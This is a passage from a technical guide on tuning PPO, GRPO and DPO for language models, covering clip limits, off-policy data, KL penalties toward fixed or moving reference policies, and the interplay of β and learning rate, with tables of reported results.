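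Dong and colleagues suggest that clipping individual tokens distorts the objective and that the model learns to exploit the distortion. The comparison of clip widths shows only a correlation across three settings, and the clip affected fewer than 4 tokens in 1,000. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a tighter clip is always safer, at least for mixture-of-experts models.

### Harmful updates on bad responses

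To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should learn to solve nearly all of them. They used each batch of 512 responses for four gradient steps. With no limit on the updates, performance eventually collapsed, while DPPO reached a nearly perfect score.

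They then went back to the unlimited method and blocked as few updates as possible. The mask removed a token's gradient only if the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since generation. This kept training stable, although the mask never blocked more than 0.5% of updates. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, training still collapsed.

A token can lose 0.5 of probability only if it started above 0.5, so all the harmful updates pushed down tokens to which the model had assigned a high probability. Qi and colleagues suspect that this damages knowledge the model already had. A wrong solution still contains a lot of correct grammar and arithmetic, but GRPO gives every token in it the same negative advantage.

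PPO's ordinary clip would also have blocked all of these updates, since a fall of 0.5 in probability always means a ratio of 0.5 or less. So the experiment shows that training needs some limit on updates from bad responses, but not that PPO's limit is too loose for them. The researchers didn't run the corresponding test on good responses because they assumed those updates were safe.

The limit had to be measured from the probabilities recorded during generation. Many programs instead recompute them with the training software before applying the clip. When Qi and colleagues did this, the mask no longer prevented collapse, and a previously stable version of DPPO also collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities avoids the problem and reduces training computation by about 25%.

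### How old the data can be

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) examines how many updates a policy can make before it needs fresh responses. The usual number is about 4, and the paper tests 1,024. By the last of those updates, the policy is learning from responses that a very different version of itself wrote.

With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the clip blocked more and more tokens as the policy moved, and accuracy levelled off early. A much wider range, from 0 to 5, restored fast learning at first, but then the policy collapsed. Just before the collapse, the average ratio on responses with negative advantages dropped sharply.

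Tian and colleagues called tokens in bad responses "triggers" if their ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Training stayed stable when they left the triggers unmasked and masked the other tokens that came after the first trigger. When they instead masked the triggers, which had seemed the obvious cause, the policy still collapsed.

The reason is that GRPO weights each token's update by that token's ratio alone. Suppose a wrong solution begins "Assume x is even", and training has made "even" 10,000 times less likely at that point. The gradient for "even" is already tiny, so masking it changes almost nothing. The later tokens may still have ratios near 1, because they remain natural continuations of that opening. GRPO keeps pushing them down at full strength, although the current policy would almost never write that opening. An exact correction would multiply each later token's weight by the ratios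 of all the tokens before it, making that weight tiny too.

The final method, μ-GRPO, uses the wide range and masks the whole of any bad response that contains a trigger. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | 4 updates per round, usual clip | 1,024 updates, usual clip | 1,024 updates, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
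| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO cut training time by about a third on average, because the system switched between generating and training only a few times. The mask removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens. However, each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same problems, which flatters volatile runs and can hide a late collapse. Differences of less than a point mean little here.

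#### Do the two diagnoses agree?

Qi et al. and Tian et al. both trace collapse to a small share of updates on bad responses. Qi et al. blame tokens whose own probability has fallen far, while Tian et al. blame tokens that have an ordinary ratio but follow a token to which the policy assigns almost no probability.

The two masks act at different times. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 still has a gradient weight of 0.33, so masking it then prevents a substantial update and may stop it from becoming a trigger. Once its ratio is below 0.0001, it is too late to prevent the drop, and only the text after it still receives large updates. The two accounts could therefore describe the early and late stages of one process.

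The age of the data probably decides which matters more. When Tian and colleagues ran their method with only 4 updates per round, no response contained a trigger, so their explanation can't account for a collapse on fresh data like the one Qi and colleagues saw. Neither team tried the other's mask, so Tian's study is the better guide for developers who reuse data for hundreds of updates, and Qi's is the better guide for those who use each batch for only a few.

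### Tests with a learned reward

All the evidence on harmful updates, old data, asymmetric limits and sequence-level clipping comes from experiments with verifiable rewards. Two methods were also tested with a learned reward.

Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO for both models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests and corrects for length, the Qwen model's win rate was 59% before training, 77% after GRPO and 81% after DPPO.

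Those scores come from step 150. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. A limit that lets the policy learn faster also lets it over-optimise sooner, so anyone who loosens the limit should evaluate more often and expect to stop earlier.

The other method is *rejection-gated policy optimisation*, from Sun and colleagues. It replaces ρ in the objective with a smooth gate,

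g(ρ) = σ( k(ρ − 1) ), with k = 5,

so the weight on each token's gradient becomes k · g · (1 − g) · ρ. This is 1.25 when ρ is 1, 0.79 when ρ is 0.8 and only 0.07 when ρ is 2. The push fades gradually instead of stopping at a boundary. Unlike PPO, though, the gate also weakens corrections. If a bad token has doubled in probability, PPO pushes it down with weight 2 and the gate with weight 0.07. The method relies on a separate KL penalty to keep the policy from getting that far.

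They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with prompts from Anthropic's human-preference data and a learned reward model, using three seeds per method:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| Rejection-gated | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

The differences in reward are well within the spread between seeds. The lower KL divergence is more convincing, but the gate may not be the cause, because the method also penalised divergence from the previous policy, and GRPO had no penalty for diverging from the original model. The paper also defines the gate in two incompatible ways, one using only the ratio to the previous policy and the other using the larger of that ratio and the ratio to the original model. The responses were scored only by the reward model used in training.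 This is too little evidence to prefer the gate to PPO's clip.

### Choosing the limits

A clip width of 0.2 is a sensible start. It performed best of the three widths tested on simulated robots, and most of the language-model experiments use it for at least the lower limit. If the policy loses variety early, raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 is a small and common change. DPPO is worth trying when learning is slow, and at least some evidence from training on learned rewards supports it. In a sensitivity test on mathematics, DPPO performed about equally well with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 on the absolute change, as it did with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15 on the two-way KL.

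The share of clipped tokens shows whether the width of the clipping range matters. In the runs of Tian and colleagues with 4 updates per round, the usual clip affected only 4 tokens in 10,000, and μ-GRPO's wide range changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Recording this share separately for each update within a batch helps, because a steep rise from the first update to the last means the batch is too old for the clip.

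**Updates per batch.** Four updates per batch is a reasonable default for language models. With a single update, clipping has almost no effect. With more updates, the policy learns more from each response. On one fixed set of responses, Tian and colleagues reached 44.2% accuracy with 1,259 small updates and 41.9% with 157 updates on batches eight times as large. Part of that gap may come from the learning rate, which they list as constant. The square-root rule would have made it 2.8 times higher for the large batches.

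Training on older data can save a lot of time. Systems that wait for long responses leave hardware idle, while systems that generate and train at the same time have to learn from outdated samples (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*). When Tian and colleagues ran generation and training in parallel, allowing data up to 1,024 updates old cut the trainer's idle time from 24% to under 1%, with almost no change in accuracy.

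Even with the mask, training worked better with some fresh data. Over 4,096 updates, average accuracy was 47.3% with eight rounds of generation, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. With a learned reward, staying near 4 updates per round is safer until someone tests older data. The judges also need recent responses to compare, which they don't get if the policy trains for 1,024 updates between rounds.

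**Effects of a tight limit.** With 1,024 updates per round, the usual clip lowered the five models' accuracy by 4 to 9 points, and μ-GRPO recovered most or all of that loss using data of the same age. A limit that is too tight is easy to miss because the training curve is smooth and levels off, as it would if the policy had learned all it could. To check, a developer can generate fresh responses from a checkpoint on the plateau and continue training from it twice, once with the old limit and once with a wider one. If only the run with the wider limit improves, the limit was too tight, and if both improve, the data were too old. With a learned reward, a separate judge has to confirm the improvement.

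## Choosing the pull towards a reference policy

PPO's clip does not stop a policy from drifting far over many batches. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If each update moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.001, a hundred updates in the same direction add up to about 0.001 × 100², or 10, while a hundred in random directions add up to only about 0.1. Real training looks more like moving in the same direction. When PPO ran without a KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

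A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference policy resists this drift, because its pull gets stronger as the policy moves away. In the simplified model of GRPO by Rad and colleagues, one form of the penalty changes the log-odds of a wrong answer at the rate

−β · (current log-odds − log-odds under the reference).

If errors in the reward push those log-odds up at a constant rate g, the log-odds settle at g/β above their reference value. Doubling β halves that distance, regardless of how many steps the policy takes to reach it.

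### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective is the average over responses y of r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into

objective = −β · average of log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

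objective = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*, the reward-tilted reference.

If the reward estimate for a response is too high by 1, its odds under the best policy are too high by a factor of exp(1/β). The table also shows the error at which a response that the reference produces one time in a million makes up half of the output, if every other response has a reward of 0.

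| β | Factor from an error of +1 | Error that raises a one-in-a-million response to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 13.8 |

A larger β suppresses improvements as well as errors, because an error of +1 in the reward has the same effect on the policy as a real advantage of +1. The penalty helps because a reward model is most likely to be badly wrong about text unlike its training data, and the reference policy rarely produces such text.

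The formula also links β to distance. If the estimated rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy raises the average estimated reward by s²/β, and its KL divergence from the reference is

D = s²/(2β²).

With s = 1, the divergence is 0.5 at β = 1 and 50 at β = 0.1. For comparison, picking the response with the highest reward out of 60,000 samples from the reference gives a divergence of only about 10. Most training runs stop before they reach the theoretical optimum, so their divergence is usually smaller than the formula's value.

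### Over-optimisation and distance

The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model gave the field its standard picture of over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted the rise and fall of the gold score with

gold score = d · (A − B · log d), where d = √KL.

The curve peaks at log d = A/B − 1. A was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, but B was smaller for larger models, so the policy could move further before quality fell when the reward model was larger.

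In the same experiments, changing the KL penalty coefficient β changed how far the policy moved from the reference policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, but may require more training steps. The 2022 experiments don't support this, though they covered only one set of PPO settings and came with a warning that the result might be sensitive to those settings.

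Later work has also found this rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related algorithms. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgments.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data. It proves, for normally distributed true rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

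√( min( log M, D ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and D is the permitted KL divergence. Once D exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of those labels. The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

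More data therefore justifies only a slightly weaker penalty. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit on divergence by ln 10, or 2.3. If the limit was 10, it becomes 12.3, and by the formula above β falls from 0.22 to 0.20 for rewards with a spread of 1. The theory cannot determine the limit itself, because the limit also depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training a new one, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement.

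A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. If the errors in the reward were normally distributed and independent of true quality, true quality would keep rising with the estimated reward, only more slowly. The 2022 experiments therefore imply some other kind of error. A few very rare responses may have hugely inflated rewards. If the reference policy writes a certain response once in a billion attempts, a policy that writes it 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of only about 0.15. But if the reward model overrates that response by 1,000, the average estimated reward rises by 10. In this case, capping extreme rewards would help more than slightly increasing β.

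### Fixed, replaced and averaged references

A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move in total, which also limits real improvement. If the reward is accurate and the policy needs to change a lot, the developer can lower β, the strength of the pull, or update the reference during training.

The simplest way to move it is to replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. Each replacement removes the accumulated pull. If the policy reaches the optimum before every replacement and the reward estimate stays the same, then after n rounds

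π_n(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β).

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and an error of +1 again multiplies a response's odds by 22,000. At the extreme, *APO* (Wang, 2025) resets the reference to the latest sampling policy at every iteration, so the reference restrains only the current update.

An *exponential moving average* changes the reference gradually. After each step, or every few steps, the program mixes some of the current policy's parameters θ into the reference's:

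θ_ref ← w · θ_ref + (1 − w) · θ.

The memory of this average is about 1/(1 − w) updates. With w = 0.99, it is 100 updates, and a checkpoint's influence halves every 69 updates. If the program updates the average only every 10 steps, the memory becomes 1,000 steps. A run of 500 steps would then include 50 updates, and the starting parameters would still make up 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the reference at the end, so in a short run this setting is close to a fixed reference.

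Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analysed how a policy moves when an averaged reference follows it. Suppose the reward gradient keeps pointing the same way. Their equations imply that the policy ends up moving at a fraction

(1 − w) / (1 − w + αβf)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. Here α is the learning rate, and f measures how strongly a parameter change in that direction affects the policy's probabilities. The table takes αβf = 0.01 and an average updated at every step.

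| w | Memory in updates | Speed of a steady drift, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 (fixed reference) | Unlimited | 0% in the end |

An averaged reference therefore slows a persistent drift but does not stop it. If the reward model overrates padded answers, the policy still moves towards padding, and the reference moves with it.

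If the average moves too fast, the pull has little effect, and the reference incorporates the policy's mistakes before anyone notices them. If training goes wrong 200 steps before the next evaluation and the reference updates every 10 steps, the bad period will make up 18% of the reference by that evaluation with w = 0.99, and 88% with w = 0.9. If the average moves too slowly, the reference holds the policy back as a fixed one would.

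Averaging doesn't protect against a penalty that is too strong. In the same analysis, the gap between policy and reference oscillates if αβf exceeds w, and grows without limit if αβf exceeds 1 + w. That second threshold is 1.99 at w = 0.99 and only 2 for a fixed reference, so the remedy is to lower α or β. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps and a gradient that changes slowly, so these numbers are only a guide for Adam.

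### Moving the reference in DPO

DPO normally keeps its reference policy fixed. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two versions, called trust-region DPO, that update the reference during training. A *soft update* mixes the policy into the reference after every step, while a *hard update* copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals.

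Moving references were meant to address a problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, so probability moves to other text. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences, averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the training pair, and both moving references reduced this shift.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, and GPT-4 compared its responses on 500 prompts with those of ordinary DPO.

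| Reference update | Wins against DPO | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, 10% of the new policy per step | 40% | 38% |
| Soft, 60% | 42% | 32% |
| Soft, 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Hard, every 64 steps | 30% | 51% |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 42% | 34% |
| Hard, every 1,024 steps | 43% | 35% |

The run has about 1,250 steps, so an interval of 512 steps replaces the reference policy only twice. Hard updates at this interval won more often than they lost in five of the six combinations of model size and dataset (three sizes, two datasets), and soft updates at 60% did so in three.

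The best update speeds were different for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. Soft updates of 80% and hard updates every 32 steps raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18% to 27% and 28%, respectively. For a version already trained to follow instructions, the rate rose only from 40% to 44% and 43%. The 18% and 40% are scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper that used the same set-up. Soft updates of 90%, or hard updates more often than every 16 steps, made training unstable.

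Memory length alone cannot explain these results. A soft update of 60% gives the reference a memory of less than two steps, yet it beat DPO on the Pythia model. Replacing the reference every 64 steps is much slower, and it clearly lost. A developer therefore can't convert a good soft setting into a good replacement interval, or the reverse.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied β and compared quality at equal distances from the starting model. At small distances, fixed and moving references did about equally well. At larger distances, DPO with a fixed reference got worse sooner, and the moving references reached a higher peak quality. In this test, then, a moving reference gave an improvement that lowering β did not, although the evidence is GPT-4's scores on 150 provocative prompts.

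### Moving the reference in reinforcement learning

Zhang and Ba tested an averaged reference with GRPO and verifiable rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% for GRPO with a fixed reference. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. In one place they credit the OlympiadBench gain to the averaged reference, and in another to the averaged reference combined with a better estimate of the KL penalty.

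Their second task separates the two changes. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine, and its score is the average over seven question-answering datasets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 30.3% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| GRPO, averaged reference | 34.8% |
| The same, with a better KL estimate | 42.3% |

GRPO usually estimates the penalty from the one token the policy sampled. A better estimate computes the penalty exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and adds a sampled correction for the rest. It also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalises the policy for giving low probability to text the reference is likely to produce. About two thirds of the total gain came from these changes to the penalty, and the rest came from moving the reference.

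With the better estimate, w = 0.99 and an update every 10 steps worked best and beat a fixed reference. An older method called WARP also averages the reference, but it penalises each token for its own divergence and that of every later token, and it scored only 10.6%. Changing how the program computes the penalty can therefore matter more than changing how the reference moves.

Evidence with learned or AI-judged rewards comes from He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They argue that PPO with a KL penalty confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the starting policy π_0 and one around the current policy π_t. As training goes on, the regions move apart and the overlap shrinks. Their objective replaces both constraints with a weighted penalty:

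β · [ a · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − a) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ].

Because the logarithms add, this equals a single penalty towards a reference proportional to π_0^a · π_t^(1−a). If a response has a probability of 1% under the starting policy and 25% under the current policy, then before rescaling this reference gives it 5% at a = 0.5 and 18% at a = 0.1.

Unlike an averaged reference, this one always pulls the policy towards the starting policy, π_0. When the policy stops changing, π equals π_t and the second term vanishes, leaving a pull of strength aβ. With β = 0.05 and a = 0.1, values from the paper's ablations, aβ is 0.005. At that strength, an error of one standard deviation would eventually multiply a response's odds by exp(200), so the limited length of the run must also have kept the policy from drifting too far.

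The fairest test of the idea changed only PPO's penalties. On the helpfulness task, PPO beat the starting policy in 81% of comparisons, PPO with both penalties in 88%, and PPO with both penalties and the clip in 90%.

The full method, DAR, also replaces the policy gradient with supervised training on the policy's own responses, weighted by their advantages. Its average win rate over the starting policy on three tasks was 92.4%, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of that lead came from summarisation, where the rates were 98% and 83%, while the two methods were almost equal on harmlessness. The gap was smaller when a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the rewards, with DAR scoring 54% and GRPO 51% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

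The double penalty does not guarantee stability. He and colleagues also tried it with a different policy-gradient update, and the reward collapsed.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers who train on verifiable rewards have dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers chose β = 0.

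There are good reasons to leave out the reference policy. A correct answer stays correct however unusual its wording, so distance from the starting model is much weaker evidence that something has gone wrong. Leaving out the reference also saves memory and computation. Lambert argues that in long tasks with many tool calls, the pressing problem is the gap between the policy that generated the data and the one being trained, and that limits on individual updates address this gap more directly. TMax's instabilities grew in conversations of more than 10 turns and did not appear in those with fewer than 5.

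Training on the policy's own responses also somewhat limits how far the policy drifts from the original model. Lambert summarises work which found that, of the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to that model.

Even with verifiable rewards, the penalty is sometimes necessary. Zhang and Ba needed a small β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

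The case for removing the pull is much weaker when rewards are learned. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimated reward, and a reward model may well have scored that response highly by mistake. When He and colleagues removed the pull towards the starting policy by setting a = 0, responses became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response. The test kept the pull towards the current policy, so limiting the size of each update was not enough to prevent these problems.

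A developer could still train on a learned reward without a penalty and stop early, since early stopping had the same effect as the penalty in the 2022 experiments. Stopping early requires a trustworthy outside judge and frequent evaluation. The penalty is a useful safeguard when evaluations are expensive or infrequent.

### Choosing β and the reference's speed

After standardising the rewards, a developer can use one pilot run with a weak penalty to estimate how far the policy can safely move from the starting model. The developer saves checkpoints, scores them with a judge not used in training, and plots the scores against the KL divergence from the starting model. If the penalty hardly changes this curve, as in the 2022 experiments, one run is enough to find roughly where the scores peak.

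The target for the real run should be somewhat below the divergence at the peak. For rewards with a spread of 1, rearranging the earlier formula gives β = 1/√(2D):

| Target KL divergence per response | Starting value of β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

These values are cautious because a run that stops before the optimum will not use its whole allowance. Open-instruct, a public training program, uses a fixed β of 0.05. For rewards with a spread of 1, the formula gives an optimum at a divergence of 200, so a run with that setting relies on early stopping to limit divergence. Divergence may be logged per response or per token, so the units are worth checking. A divergence of 10 per response is only 0.02 per token for a 500-token response.

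Instead of fixing β, a program can adjust it to reach the target. Lambert describes the controller from early work on language models:

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. That is too slow to stop a sudden collapse, but the adjustments bring runs with different seeds to about the same distance from the reference policy, which makes the runs easier to compare.

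If β is too high, the KL divergence, the estimated reward and the judge's score all level off early. If β is too low, the divergence and the estimated reward keep rising while the judge's score falls.

With a learned reward, a fixed reference is the safest start. Moving it makes sense when the policy has stopped improving at its KL limit and the judge confirms that the gains so far are real. The new reference should be a checkpoint that the judge has approved, which an automatic schedule can't ensure. Each replacement lets the policy move the same distance again, so keeping the original overall limit across four rounds requires multiplying β by four. Another option is to let most of the reference follow the policy and keep a small permanent pull towards the starting model, as He and colleagues did.

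For training with verifiable rewards, a reasonable first setting for an averaged reference is w = 0.99, updated every 10 steps, and a run with β = 0 is a useful comparison. The average's memory should cover several evaluations, so that the reference still consists mostly of good checkpoints when an evaluation reveals a fault. This setting gives a memory of about 1,000 steps, which covers five evaluations if they run every 200 steps.

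## Choosing the learning rate and β in direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the learning rate mostly determines how fast the policy moves, and β mostly determines how far it can move from the reference policy. DPO has the same two settings, but their effects overlap because its β also scales the size of each update.

### The two roles of β

With Δ again standing for the policy's log-probability margin over the reference, DPO's loss for one comparison is

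loss = −log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Differentiating with respect to Δ gives

slope = −β · exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) = −β · σ(−βΔ).

The β inside σ sets the preference scale, which is the margin at which DPO treats a preference as learned. At β = 0.1, a margin of 20 implies an 88% chance that the judge prefers the chosen response, and σ(−βΔ) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. At β = 0.01, the same margin implies only a 55% chance, and the policy needs a margin of 200 to reach 88%, so people usually expect a smaller β to let the policy move further from the reference.

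The β in front multiplies the update. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the slope is −β/2, so with plain gradient descent, a β ten times smaller makes the first update ten times smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a language model and found that the size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β.

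Lowering β therefore moves the optimal policy further from the reference model, but also slows the policy's movement towards it. In a run of fixed length, the policy can end up either closer to the reference model or further from it than with a higher β.

### The dead zone and the peak

Kruzhilov measured both effects by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ and lasted six epochs. The table shows part of the sweep, with KL divergence from the reference policy and the average margin on held-out comparisons.

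| β | KL per token | Average Δ | β × average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 3.0 |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.0025 moves the policy further from the reference, as expected. Below 0.0025 the trend reverses, and at 0.0005 the policy barely moves from the reference.

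Kruzhilov explains the shape by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that ends learning in practice, including noisy gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the final margin:

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

The slope is never steeper than β/2 while Δ is positive, so if β is below 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance τ from the start and the policy learns almost nothing. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the *dead zone*. The margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and declines at larger β. The measured peak is at a β between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies that τ is about 0.0006 and the dead zone ends near 0.0012. Fitting τ to the shape of the margin curve gives nearly the same value, but both estimates come from one sweep, so their agreement is only a consistency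 check.

At β = 0.001, in the dead zone, the policy should not have moved, but it reached a KL divergence of 0.35 per token. Under SGD, a small β has mostly the same effect as a small learning rate, so training for longer can compensate.

A peak also appears without any cutoff. Suppose each step raises the margin by s · β · σ(−βΔ), where s combines the learning rate with how sensitive the margin is to the parameters. If s stays constant, then after T steps

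βΔ + exp(βΔ) − 1 = s · T · β².

When β is small, this gives Δ ≈ sTβ/2, which grows with β. When β is large, Δ ≈ log(sTβ²)/β, which shrinks as β grows. The margin is largest when βΔ = 2, at β ≈ 2.9/√(sT). Quadrupling the training time or the learning rate therefore halves the β at which the policy moves furthest. The formula assumes constant sensitivity, but in Kruzhilov's gradient logs the sensitivity grew during training. This is probably why the measured margins fall off faster at small β than the formula predicts.

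The peak in one project's sweep is therefore a poor guide to where the peak will be in another's. The sweep measured how far the policy moved, not how good its answers were, so the peak isn't a quality target either. A KL divergence of 1 per token adds up to 300 over a 300-token response, far more than most reinforcement-learning runs would allow.

### What Adam changes

Most people train DPO with Adam or its variant AdamW, and Adam cancels nearly all of the β in front, as it does any constant factor in a loss. The cancellation fails only because Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. If h is the gradient without its factor of β, and m̂ and v̂ are Adam's averages of h and h², the step is

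α · m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸/β).

The constant matters only when β is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimates that it halves the size of the first steps at β ≈ 6.5×10⁻⁷ for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and at about 10⁻⁵ for another model. In AdamW runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, policies with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed close to the reference, while one with β = 0.001 clearly learned. Common values of β run from about 0.01 to 0.5, so Adam users are unlikely to encounter the dead zone.

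With Adam, a smaller β mostly moves the policy further, as is usually expected. In another set of AdamW runs on HelpSteer3, the smallest values of β moved the policy most.

The β inside σ sets how much each pair counts relative to the others, and Adam does not cancel this effect. Suppose one pair has a margin of 20 and another has a margin of −20, which means the policy contradicts the second pair's label. At β = 0.01 their weights are 0.45 and 0.55, so they count almost equally. At β = 0.1 the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the contradicted pair counts about seven times as much. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference but also concentrates training on pairs the policy gets wrong, some of which may be mislabelled.

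The optimiser also affects how to adjust the learning rate when β changes. If β is halved, the learning rate must be doubled with SGD to keep the first updates the same size, but it can stay the same with Adam.

### Equal losses, different policies

The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far.

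Two of Kruzhilov's settings on UltraFeedback show how misleading this can be. The runs used SGD, and the learning rates offset the difference in β. Each row averages four seeds. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which are corrected for length.

| β | Learning rate | Held-out loss | KL per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1×10⁻³ | 0.521 | 0.81 | 49% |
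| 0.02 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62% |

The two runs have nearly the same loss from the first epoch onwards, but one policy has moved three times as far in KL divergence and has a win rate 14 points lower. A developer watching only the loss would miss this difference. The losses don't always match this closely. In a similar pair of runs on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, they differed by up to 0.03.

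Kruzhilov proposes a *centred* loss that removes the β in front:

centred loss = (1/β) · log[ (1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2 ] = (DPO loss − ln 2) / β.

Dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant gives a loss whose slope with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start whatever β is. For a given β, this rescaling changes the units of the loss but not which policy minimises it. With SGD, multiplying the old learning rate by β reproduces the old run. The two settings in the table then scored 49% and 63%, about the same as before.

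β can also be set to 0 in the centred loss, which then becomes −Δ/2. With this loss, the push on a pair never weakens, however large its margin, and the runs at β = 0 were less stable than the others.

You can compute the centred loss from existing logs without retraining. For the two runs above, it is (0.521 − 0.693)/0.01 = −17.2 and (0.522 − 0.693)/0.02 = −8.6. These values clearly distinguish the two policies, but the worse policy has the lower loss. The centred loss measures how far a policy has moved better than the original loss does, but it still doesn't measure the policy's quality.

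### How much the settings matter

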